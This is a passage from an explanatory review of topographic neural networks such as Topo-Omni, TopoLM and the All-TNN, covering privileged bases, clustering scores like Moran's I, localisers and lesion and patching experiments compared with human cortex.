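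In practice, the stream still ends up with special axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied language models with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which would be very unlikely if the axes were arbitrary. Yet randomly rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, and models that had to use different axes for the stream and for the computation inside each block learned equally well. The special axes therefore seem to be a side effect of training. The researchers tentatively attributed them to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. A later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. A model with 12 million parameters did not develop special axes when it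 was trained with a simpler algorithm instead of Adam.

Rotations matter for maps because they can concentrate a feature in one unit, as well as move units around. Suppose a face feature appears in four scattered units as the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1. Some rotation turns this pattern into 2, 0, 0, 0, which puts the whole feature in one unit. Later layers can compensate exactly, so gathering a function into one place in a residual stream need not change what the model computes.

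### What a topographic loss leaves open

A topographic loss is lower for some orderings of the units than for others. In the three-unit example, the loss quadrupled when the similar pair moved to opposite ends of the row. The loss is also lower for some rotations than for others, because it compares individual units and a rotation changes what each unit responds to.

Most topographic losses depend only on which units are close together, so many layouts are equally good. A square sheet has four orientations and a mirror image of each, which gives eight layouts with the same distances between units. *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders* (Keller, Gao and Welling, 2021) uses a 64-by-64 sheet on which opposite edges count as neighbours, so sliding the whole map along also preserves the distances. That makes $64 \times 64 \times 8 = 32{,}768$ equivalent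 layouts. Two training runs with different random starts can therefore put face units in different parts of the sheet. They can also produce maps that no turn, flip or shift would align.

Comparing the relative positions of clusters is fairer, because rotating, flipping or shifting the map doesn't change them. Keller and colleagues trained their model from four random starts and each time found clusters for faces, bodies and places with similar sizes and relative positions. This is modest evidence of consistency, because the comparison was qualitative and the runs differed only in the layer with the map. They all used features from the same pretrained image classifier.

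A stricter test would train whole networks from different starts, search for the turn, flip or shift that best aligns each pair of sheets, and measure how much their clusters overlap. It would also need the same search on unrelated, equally smooth maps, because the best of 32,768 alignments will show some overlap by chance.

Whole networks may match less closely than the last layers did. Brown and colleagues reordered the units of separately trained image classifiers to match as closely as possible. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match. Except among the narrowest networks, trained networks matched each other less closely than untrained ones did, so training does not seem to lead every network to the same units.

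Other studies find more agreement. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reordered the units of one large image classifier to match another, and could then blend the two models' weights in any proportion without raising the error. Brown and colleagues reply that blending gets easier in wide networks partly because these networks tolerate noise, even if their units don't correspond. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers with the same architecture but different random starts compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If so, two models could share most of their features and still have different units to arrange on a sheet.

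Units match better across networks that share a starting point. When Brown and colleagues trained a second network that kept the first two blocks of an earlier one frozen, the units in the later layers matched much better. Topo-Omni always starts from the same pretrained Qwen model, with projections that at first change almost nothing. Repeated runs might therefore put their face patches in similar places, but this similarity would come from the shared starting model and would not extend to models built on a different one.

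### The anatomy that human brains share

Human brains get a common layout from anatomy. In *Correction of Distortion in Flattened Representations of the Cortical Surface*, Benson, Butt and colleagues (2014) used a template to predict the location and layout of the visual areas V1, V2 and V3 in new people from their cortical folds alone. The predictions remained accurate further from the centre of gaze than the data used to build the template.

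The agreement weakens in later visual areas. *Retinotopic Maps, Spatial Tuning, and Locations of Human Visual Areas* averaged people's maps after aligning their cortical folds. The average stayed clear in the early areas but blurred towards the side of the brain, where the maps varied more between people. The fusiform face area also varies widely in shape, size and location, though *Spatial tuning of face part representations within face-selective areas* notes that the mid-fusiform sulcus, a small groove present in most people, helps to predict where it lies.

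A trained sheet has no anatomical landmarks. AlKhamissi and colleagues state that Topo-Omni does not model the two hemispheres, the folds of the cortex or the exact relative positions of human regions. They suspect that the lack of anatomical markers explains some differences between its visual maps and the brain's. Their design fixes the coarse layout of vision, audio and language. To find a region within one of those parts, an engineer would have to run a localiser on each newly trained model, whereas a neurologist can estimate where a patient's V1 is from an ordinary anatomical scan.

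### Maps fitted after training

If someone can arrange the units of a finished network into a convincing map, training with a map must offer some further benefit to be worthwhile. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) produced such arrangements without retraining, using a method with three main steps.

1. Average each unit's activation over every group of inputs, such as images of each digit, and subtract its average over all groups. This gives each unit a profile.
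2. Place units with similar profiles near one another in two dimensions, then spread them out to fill a disc.
3. Colour the disc by the units' activations for one group at a time.

Krug and colleagues compared 11 layout methods on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The best method overall placed the units with UMAP, a standard technique for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and then spaced them evenly. The resulting pictures have large, smooth regions of high and low activity, like maps of brain activity.

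The pictures can help people find labelling errors. In one test, the researchers deliberately relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in a set of test images as trousers. The network seemed to get many "trousers" wrong, but the map for those images closely resembled the map for T-shirts, which exposed the labelling error. Comparing the two groups' average activations would reveal the same similarity without a map, but a picture makes it easier for a person to notice. The mapping method also works on models already in use, unlike topographic training.

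Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, reproduced more of the cortex's organisation. They fitted a 20-by-20 self-organising map to the 4,096 activations in a late layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, without changing the classifier's weights. The map had large zones for animals and for objects, a second large-scale division between big and small things, and smaller clusters for faces and scenes. The large-scale zones did not appear when they fitted the map to an untrained network or directly to pixels, so the classifier had already learned these distinctions and the fitting step only arranged them in space.

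The two kinds of map allow different experiments. Krug and colleagues arranged the network's own units, so someone could silence a patch of their map and see what the network got wrong. The 400 units in Doshi and Konkle's map are new combinations of AlexNet's activations. AlexNet does not use them, so silencing them would not change its answers.

A layout fitted after training also has limits, because a position on a square grid has at most eight immediate neighbours. If one unit correlates equally with a dozen others that do not resemble one another, no arrangement can put all of them next to it. Reordering leaves the units' responses unchanged, whereas topographic training can change them to fit a sheet better.

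### What training with the penalty changed

Ranka and colleagues found some evidence of such a change. The table shows averages for their image classifiers at three strengths of the topographic penalty. The fourth column gives the number of independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in a layer's activations. The last column gives the effect of patching a class's 16 most active units, relative to patching 16 random ones.

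| Penalty strength | Accuracy | Distance between the 16 units (grid steps) | Directions for 95% of variation | Patching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 10.60 | 166.7 | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 10.53 | 158.3 | 2.27 |
| 1.0 | 59.6% | 9.95 | 142.3 | 2.79 |

Reordering or rotating the units cannot change the number of directions, so the fall from 167 to 142 shows that training with the penalty changed the activations themselves. Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since the weaker penalty also reduced the number but did not lower accuracy.

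The patching ratio is harder to interpret. With the weaker penalty it rose from 1.68 to 2.27, although the 16 units were not significantly closer together than in the control. Their greater influence probably did not come from their closeness on the sheet. A change of axes could partly explain the increase. The penalty acts on weights whose outputs go straight into the residual stream, where a rotation can concentrate an effect in fewer units without changing the model's answers.

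Two further controls would help. The first, which Ranka and colleagues suggest as future work, is to fit a self-organising map to the ordinary network after training. The second is to keep the penalty but give each unit a few random partners instead of its neighbours on the grid. These partners would not form a sheet, so if the patching ratio rose just as much, the two-dimensional layout would not be the cause. Shuffling the units' positions before training would not test this, because their starting weights are random and the shuffled sheet would be equivalent to the original.

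### Topo-Omni's sheet as a change of coordinates

Topo-Omni's sheets sit in the residual stream, where the choice of axes is largely arbitrary. Each projection $W$ converts the stream's activations $h$ into positions on the sheet. In effect, $W$ is a learned change of coordinates that can rotate the activations and also stretch some directions relative to others.

AlKhamissi and colleagues drive or suppress a region by adding a pattern $v$ to the activations on its part of the sheet. Converting back to the stream gives

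$$W^{-1}(Wh + v) = h + W^{-1}v$$

This is the same as adding the fixed pattern $W^{-1}v$ directly to the stream. Researchers already steer ordinary language models by adding such patterns, so the intervention does not require a sheet. The map adds the restriction that the pattern must come from one compact patch, which is valuable if it leads to cleaner effects than a pattern chosen without it.

Some of Topo-Omni's resemblance to the brain does not seem to depend on its map. In the same study, AlKhamissi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the model without the spatial loss, then used localisers to select its face, scene, object and word units. These units' responses to the different types of stimulus matched those of the corresponding human regions about as well as Topo-Omni's did.

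### Positions that the connections enforce

A convolutional layer's activations form a stack of grids, one per filter. The order of the filters is arbitrary, but position within each grid matters because the grid keeps the layout of the image. The next layer's filters read small neighbourhoods of these grids, so shuffling the points within a grid would give those filters the wrong inputs and ruin the output.

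Convolutional networks are retinotopic by construction, and every training run has the same map in the same orientation. Silencing the top left of an early layer removes information about the top left of the image, much as a small lesion in V1 removes information about one part of the visual field. But the map covers only position in the visual field. It doesn't arrange units by what they respond to, such as edges, faces or tools, because every point has the same set of filters. TopoNets add such an arrangement by ordering the filters.

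In the All-TNN, where each position learns its own features, a unit's position gives some indication of both what it detects and how much the network's accuracy depends on it. Lu and colleagues found that units near the centre of the first layer learned to detect a wider variety of edge angles than units near the border. This happened in every training run, although nothing in the design favours the centre. They think this is because the middle of a photograph usually contains the most useful information for naming the object. Silencing half the units in the most varied regions cut accuracy to 58% of its original level, compared with 91% for the most uniform regions.

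Penalties on connection length also tie position to the network's structure. Truong and Hasson describe an early example by Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan (1992), who penalised each weight in proportion to the distance between the units it connected. Neighbouring units came to respond alike, and the network had fewer strong long-range connections. If someone shuffled the units of such a network, its connections would still show roughly which units had been neighbours.

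Such structure does not guarantee a division of labour. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks from two modules of 25 units each. Each module saw its own image of a handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on both digits, but only on whether the other digit was odd or even, so ideally the modules had to exchange just one bit of information. The researchers varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules that were present, and measured structural modularity as

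$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

$Q$ is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and 0.5 when they are separate. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by training probes to read each digit from each module, silencing one module at a time, and checking how much each module's activity depended on each digit. Even when $Q$ was above 0.4, the modules specialised only weakly. With 25 units per module, a $Q$ of 0.4 corresponds to about 69 of the 625 possible connections between the modules. Specialisation rose sharply only when the modules were almost completely separate.

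Modules also specialised more when the two digits were unrelated, when each module had its own input, and when units or connections were scarce. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both alone. These are toy networks, and the result applies most closely to designs that rely on short or local connections, since a topographic loss can act directly on what units respond to. Large models may have plenty of spare capacity, so a designer cannot assume that limiting the connections between regions will make each region specialise.

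### Where the comparison with cortex holds

The comparison with cortex holds best for similarity between neighbouring units. Where a map has formed, in cortex or on a model's sheet of units, the response at one position helps predict the responses around it. A researcher can then describe a region after sampling a few of its units and plot its activity as a readable picture.

The analogy with cortex is weaker for the physical consequences of position, such as a shared blood supply or the extra energy that long connections need. Moving a unit across the sheet doesn't change how much time or energy a graphics processor needs to run the network, and an experimenter can silence a scattered set of units as easily as a compact one. A chip that kept each patch of the sheet in its own core would be closer to the brain, because signals between distant cores would take more time and energy, and a broken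 core would silence a whole patch.

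## Whether similar units gather into regions that can be found

Topographic training is meant to put similar units next to each other, and the published maps of most models show this arrangement. But some standard steps for drawing and scoring these maps can make scattered units look clustered, so the evidence depends on how clustering was measured.

### From a localiser to a clustering score

The procedure copies the analysis of a brain scan.

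1. Run a localiser, such as faces against objects, and record each unit's activations.
2. Compute a t-value for each unit. Deb and colleagues use $t = (\mu_c - \mu_o)/\sqrt{\sigma_c^2/N_c + \sigma_o^2/N_o}$, where $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $N$ are the mean, standard deviation and number of responses to the target category $c$ and to the other categories $o$.
3. Correct for the number of tests. TopoLM has 18,816 units, so about 940 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Rathi and colleagues use a stricter threshold, which aims to keep chance results to 5% of the units that pass.
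4. Smooth the map by replacing each value with a weighted average of the values around it. This imitates an fMRI voxel, which pools many neurons.
5. Score how strongly similar values cluster.

Rathi and colleagues smooth the activations before computing t-values, while AlKhamissi and colleagues apply the threshold first and then smooth the map of units that passed it.

The usual clustering score is Moran's I:

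$$I = \frac{N}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value at position $i$, $\bar x$ is the average over all $N$ positions, $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all $w_{ij}$. The score is positive when neighbours tend to fall on the same side of the average, close to 0 when a large map has no pattern, and negative when high and low values alternate.

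Suppose six units in a row have the values 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1. The average is 0. Four of the five neighbouring pairs match and one does not, so their products add up to 3, or 6 when each pair counts in both directions. $W$ is 10, and $I = (6/10)\times(6/6) = 0.6$. In the order 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, only two pairs match, and the score is −0.2, equal to the average score for these six values in random order.

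Smoothing replaces each value in both rows with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours. The clustered row then rises to 0.73, and the scattered row jumps to 0.40, although its units are in no better order than before. Smoothing has the same effect in real models. Rathi and colleagues gave TopoLM and its non-topographic control the verbs and nouns from an fMRI study and mapped each unit's preference.

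| Map | Moran's I before smoothing | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered row of six | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Scattered row of six | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| TopoLM, verbs against nouns | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| TopoLM's control, verbs against nouns | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The smoothed control scores higher than unsmoothed TopoLM. The same contrast scored 0.96 in people, but the scanner had already averaged signals from many neurons. Smoothed scores are therefore the fair comparison with a brain, while unsmoothed scores are better for comparing a model with its control.

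Thresholds can also mislead, because setting every non-significant unit to zero fills the map with large patches of identical values, which raises Moran's I. Rathi and colleagues avoid this by scoring the whole map. A variant, island Moran's I, scores each connected patch of significant units separately and averages the results, so small and large patches count equally.

A high clustering score also doesn't show that the model represents the feature. On the verb–noun contrast, a version of the Topoformer scored 0.66 before smoothing, more than TopoLM, yet only about 11% of its units passed the significance test. With a second set of words, no units passed, but the scores were still about 0.60. This is probably because neighbouring units with correlated activations also share random fluctuations, so even meaningless differences form smooth patches. Shuffling the stimulus labels and rescoring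 the map would show how much of the clustering arises this way.

### The regions in Topo-Omni

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran Topo-Omni on the same localisers that Marvi and colleagues had designed for people. For the visual categories, they used some runs to select units and others to measure them. The table gives the strength of each region's preference as $d'$, the difference between average responses measured in standard deviations.

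| Region | Contrast | Part of the model | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Faces against objects | Vision encoder | 0.36 |
| Scenes | Scenes against objects | Vision encoder | 0.21 |
| Bodies | Body parts against objects | Vision encoder | 0.21 |
| Written words | Words against objects | Vision encoder | 0.19 |
| Objects | Objects against words | Vision encoder | 0.14 |
| Speech | Nonsense words against scrambled speech | Audio encoder | 0.19 |
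| Language | Sentences against nonsense words | Language module | 1.39 |
| Demanding problems | Arithmetic against story questions | Language module | 0.54 |
| Theory of mind | Questions about false beliefs against questions about outdated photographs | Language module | 0.15 |

Most of these preferences are weak. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, a $d'$ of 0.36 means that a random face produces a higher response than a random other stimulus about 60% of the time, compared with 54% for objects and 84% for language. The differences are still highly significant because hundreds of units show the same preference. Keller and colleagues used a stricter standard in their earlier vision model, counting a unit as selective only if the difference was at least 0.85 standard deviations.

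The audio encoder also has a region that responds more strongly to human voices than to other sounds, and among voices, more strongly to speech than to laughs, cries and coughs.

The parts of Topo-Omni look neatly divided partly because AlKhamissi and colleagues searched for visual regions only in the vision encoder, just as fMRI researchers search only in the visual system. Without that limit, the search also finds regions in the language module whose units prefer visual categories. Finding everything in Topo-Omni that responds to faces would therefore mean searching the whole sheet.

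### Maps of position, pitch and edge angle

Topo-Omni also has a partial map of the visual field. AlKhamissi and colleagues showed it rotating wedges and contracting rings, averaged each unit's response over 15 images per position, and took the position with the highest response as the unit's preference. In part of the sheet, preferred angle and eccentricity changed smoothly from unit to unit, although the training included no retinotopic target. However, the researchers smoothed the activations before calculating the preferences, which would make any map look more orderly.

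Unlike in the brain's map, preferred eccentricity did not increase across the processing stages, and there were no clear pinwheels, which are points around which preferences rotate through every possible angle. The lack of pinwheels is hard to interpret because those in the primary visual cortex belong to its map of edge angles, whereas wedges test position in the visual field.

The researchers tested the audio encoder with pure tones from 100 to 7,000 hertz. Neighbouring units tended to respond most strongly to similar pitches, but the sheet had no single gradient from low to high like the one in human auditory cortex.

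Several vision models develop maps of edge angle. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports pinwheels in the early layers of a TDANN. Lu and colleagues found a smooth map in the first layer of the All-TNN but not in either of their non-topographic controls. *TDSNNs* (2025) extends the approach to spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, and reports smoother maps of properties such as colour than non-topographic versions produce. In *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026), a TDANN trained on video formed pinwheels for the direction of motion in a layer meant to resemble the brain's motion area. Maps of simple visual properties are among the more widely replicated results in this field, although Topo-Omni reproduces them only in part.

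### The same model without the topographic loss

The most informative test of Topo-Omni's regions is a comparison with a control model, which AlKhamissi and colleagues fine-tuned on the same videos without the spatial loss. They ran ten localisers across the full sheet of each model. They kept the units that passed a threshold of 0.001 after correction, smoothed the maps, and computed island Moran's I.

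Both models had similar numbers of selective units, with preferences of similar strength. In Topo-Omni these units formed large connected clusters, while in the control they were scattered. Topo-Omni scored higher on all ten localisers. The spatial loss therefore seems to have gathered the selective units without creating their selectivity, which both models got from the original Qwen model.

For the voice localiser, for example, the published statistics imply 79 islands of selective units in Topo-Omni and 418 in the control. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the control's small clusters mainly to smoothing. Topo-Omni's islands were about as clustered as those in fMRI data from 218 people, and the control's were much less clustered.

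Some of this contrast was guaranteed, because the order of units in an ordinary network is arbitrary. A stricter test would use as its control an ordinary network whose units were arranged into a map after training.

The gain in clustering was large for vision and hearing but much smaller for language, demanding problems and theory of mind. No theory-of-mind units passed the 0.001 threshold, so the researchers relaxed it to 0.05 for that localiser. The weak result for theory of mind matters for oversight because reasoning about other people's beliefs is closer to deception than recognising faces is.

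AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the type of input. They trained the sheet on video and sound, but the three cognitive localisers feed text straight into the language module, so the spatial loss never acted on activations from those inputs. This explanation is plausible, and they could test it by adding text to the training data or by running the localisers with spoken sentences. Another possible cause is that the loss compares activations averaged over two seconds, which may blur differences between individual words.

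Units with a strong preference do not always form a compact region. Topo-Omni's language units have by far the highest $d'$ in the table, yet the map improved their clustering much less than that of the face units.

### Clusters in language models

TopoLM shows that text can produce clear clusters when the spatial loss acts on text during training. Rathi and colleagues ran a localiser with 160 sentences and 160 strings of nonsense words. They grew each cluster from the most selective unit, adding the most selective neighbouring unit until none passed the threshold, and discarded clusters of fewer than ten units. Several language clusters appeared, and most responded to different kinds of text in the same way.

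The TopoLM paper also tested a finer distinction from an earlier fMRI study, which found that people's brains respond differently to concrete verbs and nouns, such as "knit" and "rice", but not to abstract ones, such as "heal" and "clue". Before smoothing, TopoLM's verb–noun map scored 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract words, while the control scored 0.11 and 0.12. The spatial loss has no term for concreteness, so this result is more informative than the existence of clusters alone.

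The match with the brain is incomplete because TopoLM's language areas, unlike human ones, do not respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. The control has the same shortcoming, which suggests that the underlying language model causes it.

Deb and colleagues also tested whether units in their small topographic language models cluster by how much of the surrounding text affects them. They swapped words in the input and measured how far away a swap could be and still affect each unit. Units in some clusters depended on only a few nearby words, while units in others combined information over longer stretches. A third kind of cluster fitted neither description. Studies of people have found similar differences across language cortex.

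These clusters could help someone find where a model combines information over long passages, but they don't show where it handles a given topic. Binhuraib and colleagues are more cautious about the Topoformer, writing that its two-dimensional pictures helped but that the dimensions along which the map was organised "were not easily interpreted".

### Which penalties produce clusters

Region-like clusters in vision models date back to at least 2019, when *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* reported a layout of face and object preferences similar to that in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. Two years later, Keller and colleagues compared their own topographic model with a rebuilt TDANN and an ordinary AlexNet. All three had face-selective units, but only the two topographic models had face clusters. The TDANN was trained with faces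 as a labelled category, while Keller and colleagues' model was trained without labels. Lu and colleagues later found clusters for faces, scenes and tools in the last layer of the All-TNN, but none in their controls.

These models use different penalties, and Truong and Hasson's comparison shows that the choice affects whether neighbouring units respond alike. They computed Moran's I for the activations that each image produced on their 11-by-11 sheets. Penalising differences between neighbours' weights gave positive scores, which rose as the penalty got stronger. Penalising differences between neighbours' activations gave negative scores, because it produced stripes of high and low activation. The control scored close to 0.

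Truong and Hasson also measured the average distance between units whose activations correlated above a chosen level. Under the weight penalty, these units were always closer together than in the control. With the activation penalty, the distances were about the same as in the control, and sometimes slightly longer. In the digit classifiers, the distances were shortest at a moderate weight penalty and grew again as the penalty increased. Moran's I kept rising over the same range, so a smoother sheet can have less compact groups of similar units.

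Clusters appeared when Truong and Hasson replaced the local activation penalty with one that also made distant units less alike. This supports their argument that the loss directly produces such clusters.

The penalties also changed what the units learned. With handwritten digits, the weight penalty produced more units whose responses grew stronger towards the edge of the image, while the activation penalty produced more units that responded more strongly to the centre.

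### A compact region can respond to several things

Finding a region involves three separate results: the model has units that prefer a feature, those units lie close together, and they respond to that feature alone. Topo-Omni's control has units that prefer the feature, but they don't lie close together. In topographic models, the units that prefer a feature often lie close together but also respond to other features.

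Topo-Omni's vision encoder has a coherent body region, but that region responds about as strongly to faces as to bodies. In the vision model by Deb and colleagues, the maps of face and body preference had a similarity of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.41 for faces and scenes. Keller and colleagues also found that many units preferred both faces and bodies, even with a strict threshold.

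This overlap is unsurprising, because faces and bodies usually appear together and a loss that rewards correlated neighbours will tend to place their units side by side. Face and body areas are also close together in the human brain. But someone who ran only the body localiser and labelled the patch "bodies" would misread its activity whenever a face appeared.

Topographic training also does not seem to make single units more selective. Ranka and colleagues scored each unit's selectivity from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.234 without their penalty and 0.236 at its highest strength.

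Activity can also extend well beyond a region. When Keller and colleagues showed their model single images, units responded across the sheet, though most strongly in the region for the image's category. Units outside the region may therefore carry information too, as in the brain's body map. Only experiments such as suppressing the face units can show whether the model depends on that region.

### Searching for regions nobody chose to test

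A localiser tests only for properties its designer thought of, so it would miss a region for an unexpected property, however compact the region was. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried to get around this by using a set of videos to come up with the contrasts.

1. They cut 49 short videos into two-second segments and used a separate model to turn each segment into a list of numbers that reflects its content.
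2. They merged similar segments step by step into a tree, with broad groups at the top and narrow ones at the bottom.
3. Working down the tree, they compared Topo-Omni's activations for each group with its activations for all the other segments. The median t-value across units became the group's score, and they kept dividing groups while the scores improved.
4. They used the final groups as localisers on fMRI data from 83 people who had watched the same videos.

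The search rediscovered a face network, which served as a check on the method. It also suggested two networks, one for animals and one for natural landscapes, that nobody had described before, as far as the researchers know. In people, both sets of segments activated parts of the prefrontal cortex, mostly on the right.

The two new networks need further testing. All 135 animal segments came from one wildlife video, and all 105 landscape segments came from one mountain-biking video. Each contrast compares a single video with the rest, so the brain responses could reflect that video's music, pace or mood. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the finding rests on one dataset and needs to be tested with new stimuli and participants.

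The map also contributed little to the search. A separate model grouped the segments, and the median t-value does not depend on where units are, so shuffling the units on the sheet would have produced the same groups. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a non-topographic version of the model could supply the scores. The median could also miss a compact region. If 1% of units responded strongly to snakes and the rest did not respond to them, the median would hardly change.

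The map would let a researcher search by location instead of starting from stimuli. Because neighbouring units respond alike, the researcher could sample every fourth unit in each direction on one of TopoLM's sheets, or 49 units instead of 784, and look for the inputs that activate each one most. How well this worked would depend on how similar the neighbours are, and TopoLM's unsmoothed score of 0.48 for verbs and nouns suggests that the sample would miss some things. It would also depend on the inputs, since a search of 49 videos can't reveal a region for something that none of them shows.

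## Whether removing a region removes one function

The most direct way to test whether removing a region removes one function is to draw a boundary on the sheet, silence every unit inside it and see what the model can no longer do. Few experiments have done this. Researchers usually rank units by how strongly they respond to one type of input, such as faces, and silence the highest-ranked units wherever they lie. This shows whether selective units matter, but the method works just as well on a network without a map.

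| Model | How the researchers chose units | What they did to the units | Did they repeat it in a control without the map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topo-Omni | By response | Shifted activations away from a category | No |
| All-TNN | By area of the sheet | Silenced them | Yes |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet-100 | By response | Copied in activations from another image | Yes |
| TDANN used to guide stimulation in monkeys | By distance from a simulated electrode | Added activity | No |
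| Ordinary language models | By response | Mostly set activations to zero | These models have no map |

In *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex* (2022), Nicholas Blauch, Marlene Behrmann and David Plaut trained a vision model with a penalty on long connections, and it developed clusters for faces, objects and scenes. They then silenced circular patches centred on each cluster. Each lesion impaired the cluster's own category most and the others somewhat, a graded pattern also seen in many stroke patients.

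### Suppressing face units in Topo-Omni

AlKhamissi and colleagues report a much more selective deficit. When they suppressed the most face-selective 10% of units in the face region of Topo-Omni's vision encoder, the model's ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, but it still recognised bodies, scenes and objects nearly as well as before. Suppressing the body, scene or object units left face identification almost intact.

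The researchers did not set these units to zero. They first computed a face direction, which is the units' average activations for faces minus their average for all other categories:

$$v_{\text{face}} = \bar a_{\text{faces}} - \bar a_{\text{others}}$$

They then added $\lambda v_{\text{face}}$ to the activations, using a negative $\lambda$ to suppress the response to faces and a positive $\lambda$ to strengthen it. When $\lambda$ is −1, the chosen units respond to a face at about their average level for other stimuli.

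This method is more likely than silencing to spare other functions. Suppose a patch has two units, and a face raises both activations by 2. An indoor setting raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1, and an outdoor setting does the opposite. Later layers detect faces from the sum of the two activations and the setting from the difference between them.

| Activations for a face indoors | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum (face) | Difference (setting) |
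|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| After subtracting the face direction (2, 2) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| After setting both units to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the direction removes only the face, while silencing the patch also removes the setting. The spared categories in Topo-Omni may therefore show that the face direction is specific to faces, even if the units in the patch also have other functions. Silencing those units would test whether they do.

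The near-total loss of face identification is still striking, because 90% of the face region's units received no direct suppression. How much we can learn from it depends on the size of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the suppressed units would signal "not a face" more strongly than they do for any ordinary picture, which could override intact units elsewhere.

The body region is a useful comparison because it responds about as strongly to faces as to bodies. Subtracting the body direction should also have greatly reduced its response to faces, yet the model still identified them. A region can evidently respond to faces without being needed to recognise them.

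These results are only half of a double dissociation. The published results for suppressing the body, scene and object regions cover only face identification, so it is unclear whether suppressing them impaired identification of their own categories. If suppressing the scene units had little effect on scenes, its small effect on faces would be unsurprising. There is some reason to suspect that suppressing these regions has weaker effects, because driving them did. When the researchers drove 15% of the face-selective units, the model identified nearly every stimulus as a face, but driving body, scene or object units had a much smaller effect.

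The main gap is that AlKhamissi and colleagues do not report suppressing face units in the control model. That model had comparable selective units, so they could have ranked its face units, computed a face direction and subtracted it in the same way. They argue that ordinary networks offer no compact target for suppression, but software can suppress units without one. If face identification also collapsed in the control while other categories survived, the map would not explain the clean deficit.

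### Silencing varied and uniform areas

In the journal version of this experiment, Lu and colleagues silenced 25% of the units in the All-TNN's sheet, either where neighbours preferred many different edge angles or where they preferred nearly the same one. The table shows the average accuracy on photographs in 565 categories. The control is the same model without the smoothness penalty.

| Smoothness penalty | Intact | Varied areas silenced | Uniform areas silenced |
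|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 37.0% | 32.1% | 25.7% |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 34.5% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
| $\alpha = 10$ | 35.9% | 10.2% | 29.1% |
| $\alpha = 100$ | 35.7% | 10.1% | 24.5% |

In the All-TNN, a lesion's position clearly affects how much damage it does. At the middle setting, silencing varied areas lowered performance by 25.7 percentage points, nearly four times as much as silencing uniform ones. The control showed the opposite pattern, but its two lesions were less distinct because variety hardly differed across its sheet.

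Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. When neighbouring units detect nearly the same thing, the network can lose many of them and still have the information. Their results support this for mild smoothing, but the benefit shrinks as the smoothing penalty gets stronger. Silencing uniform areas lowered performance by 4.0 points at the weakest penalty, 6.8 at the middle one and 11.2 at the strongest, which is about the same as the control's loss of 11.3. One possible reason is that with very strong smoothing, a uniform area contains nearly all the units that detect a particular edge in one part of the image, so silencing the area removes that information completely.

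The location of the objects makes the result harder to interpret. Varied areas lie mostly near the centre of the sheet, which receives the centre of the photograph, where the object usually is. Lu and colleagues trained one network on images shifted towards the bottom right, and the varied area moved with them. Silencing it cut accuracy from 25% to 3.5%, whereas silencing uniform areas cut it only to 22.1%. This rules out a central position on the sheet as the cause of the harm. But the objects and the varied features moved together, so the lesion may have been so harmful because it stopped the network from processing the part of the image that contained the object. Silencing the same positions in the control would help to show whether the harm came from losing that part of the image or from losing the varied features.

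The experiment measured overall accuracy, so it cannot show whether a lesion removed one function and spared others. The All-TNN's last layer would be a better place to test this, because it has clusters for faces, scenes and tools. Every unit there receives input from the whole image, so silencing the face cluster would not stop the network from processing one part of the image.

### Patching units in a vision transformer

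Ranka and colleagues made the most detailed comparison between models with and without a topographic loss. They trained nine small vision transformers (ViT-S, with 12 blocks) on ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 training photographs in 100 classes. They used three penalty strengths, with three random starts for each.

Their penalty sums the squared differences between neighbouring units' weights in the matrix that produces each attention layer's output. They call it TopoLoss, but it works differently from Deb and colleagues' loss of the same name. Like Truong and Hasson's weight penalty, it can fall simply because the weights shrink.

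The patching test worked as follows.

1. For one of 20 randomly chosen classes, find the 16 units, out of 384, that are most active on images of that class.
2. Run the network on an image from another class, but replace those 16 activations with their values for an image of the chosen class.
3. Record how far the network's output score moves, ignoring whether it rises or falls.
4. Repeat with 16 random units, and divide the first change by the second.

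The average ratio reported earlier rose from 1.68 without the penalty to 2.79 with a strong one. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty concentrates influence over the output in local groups of units without making individual units easier to interpret.

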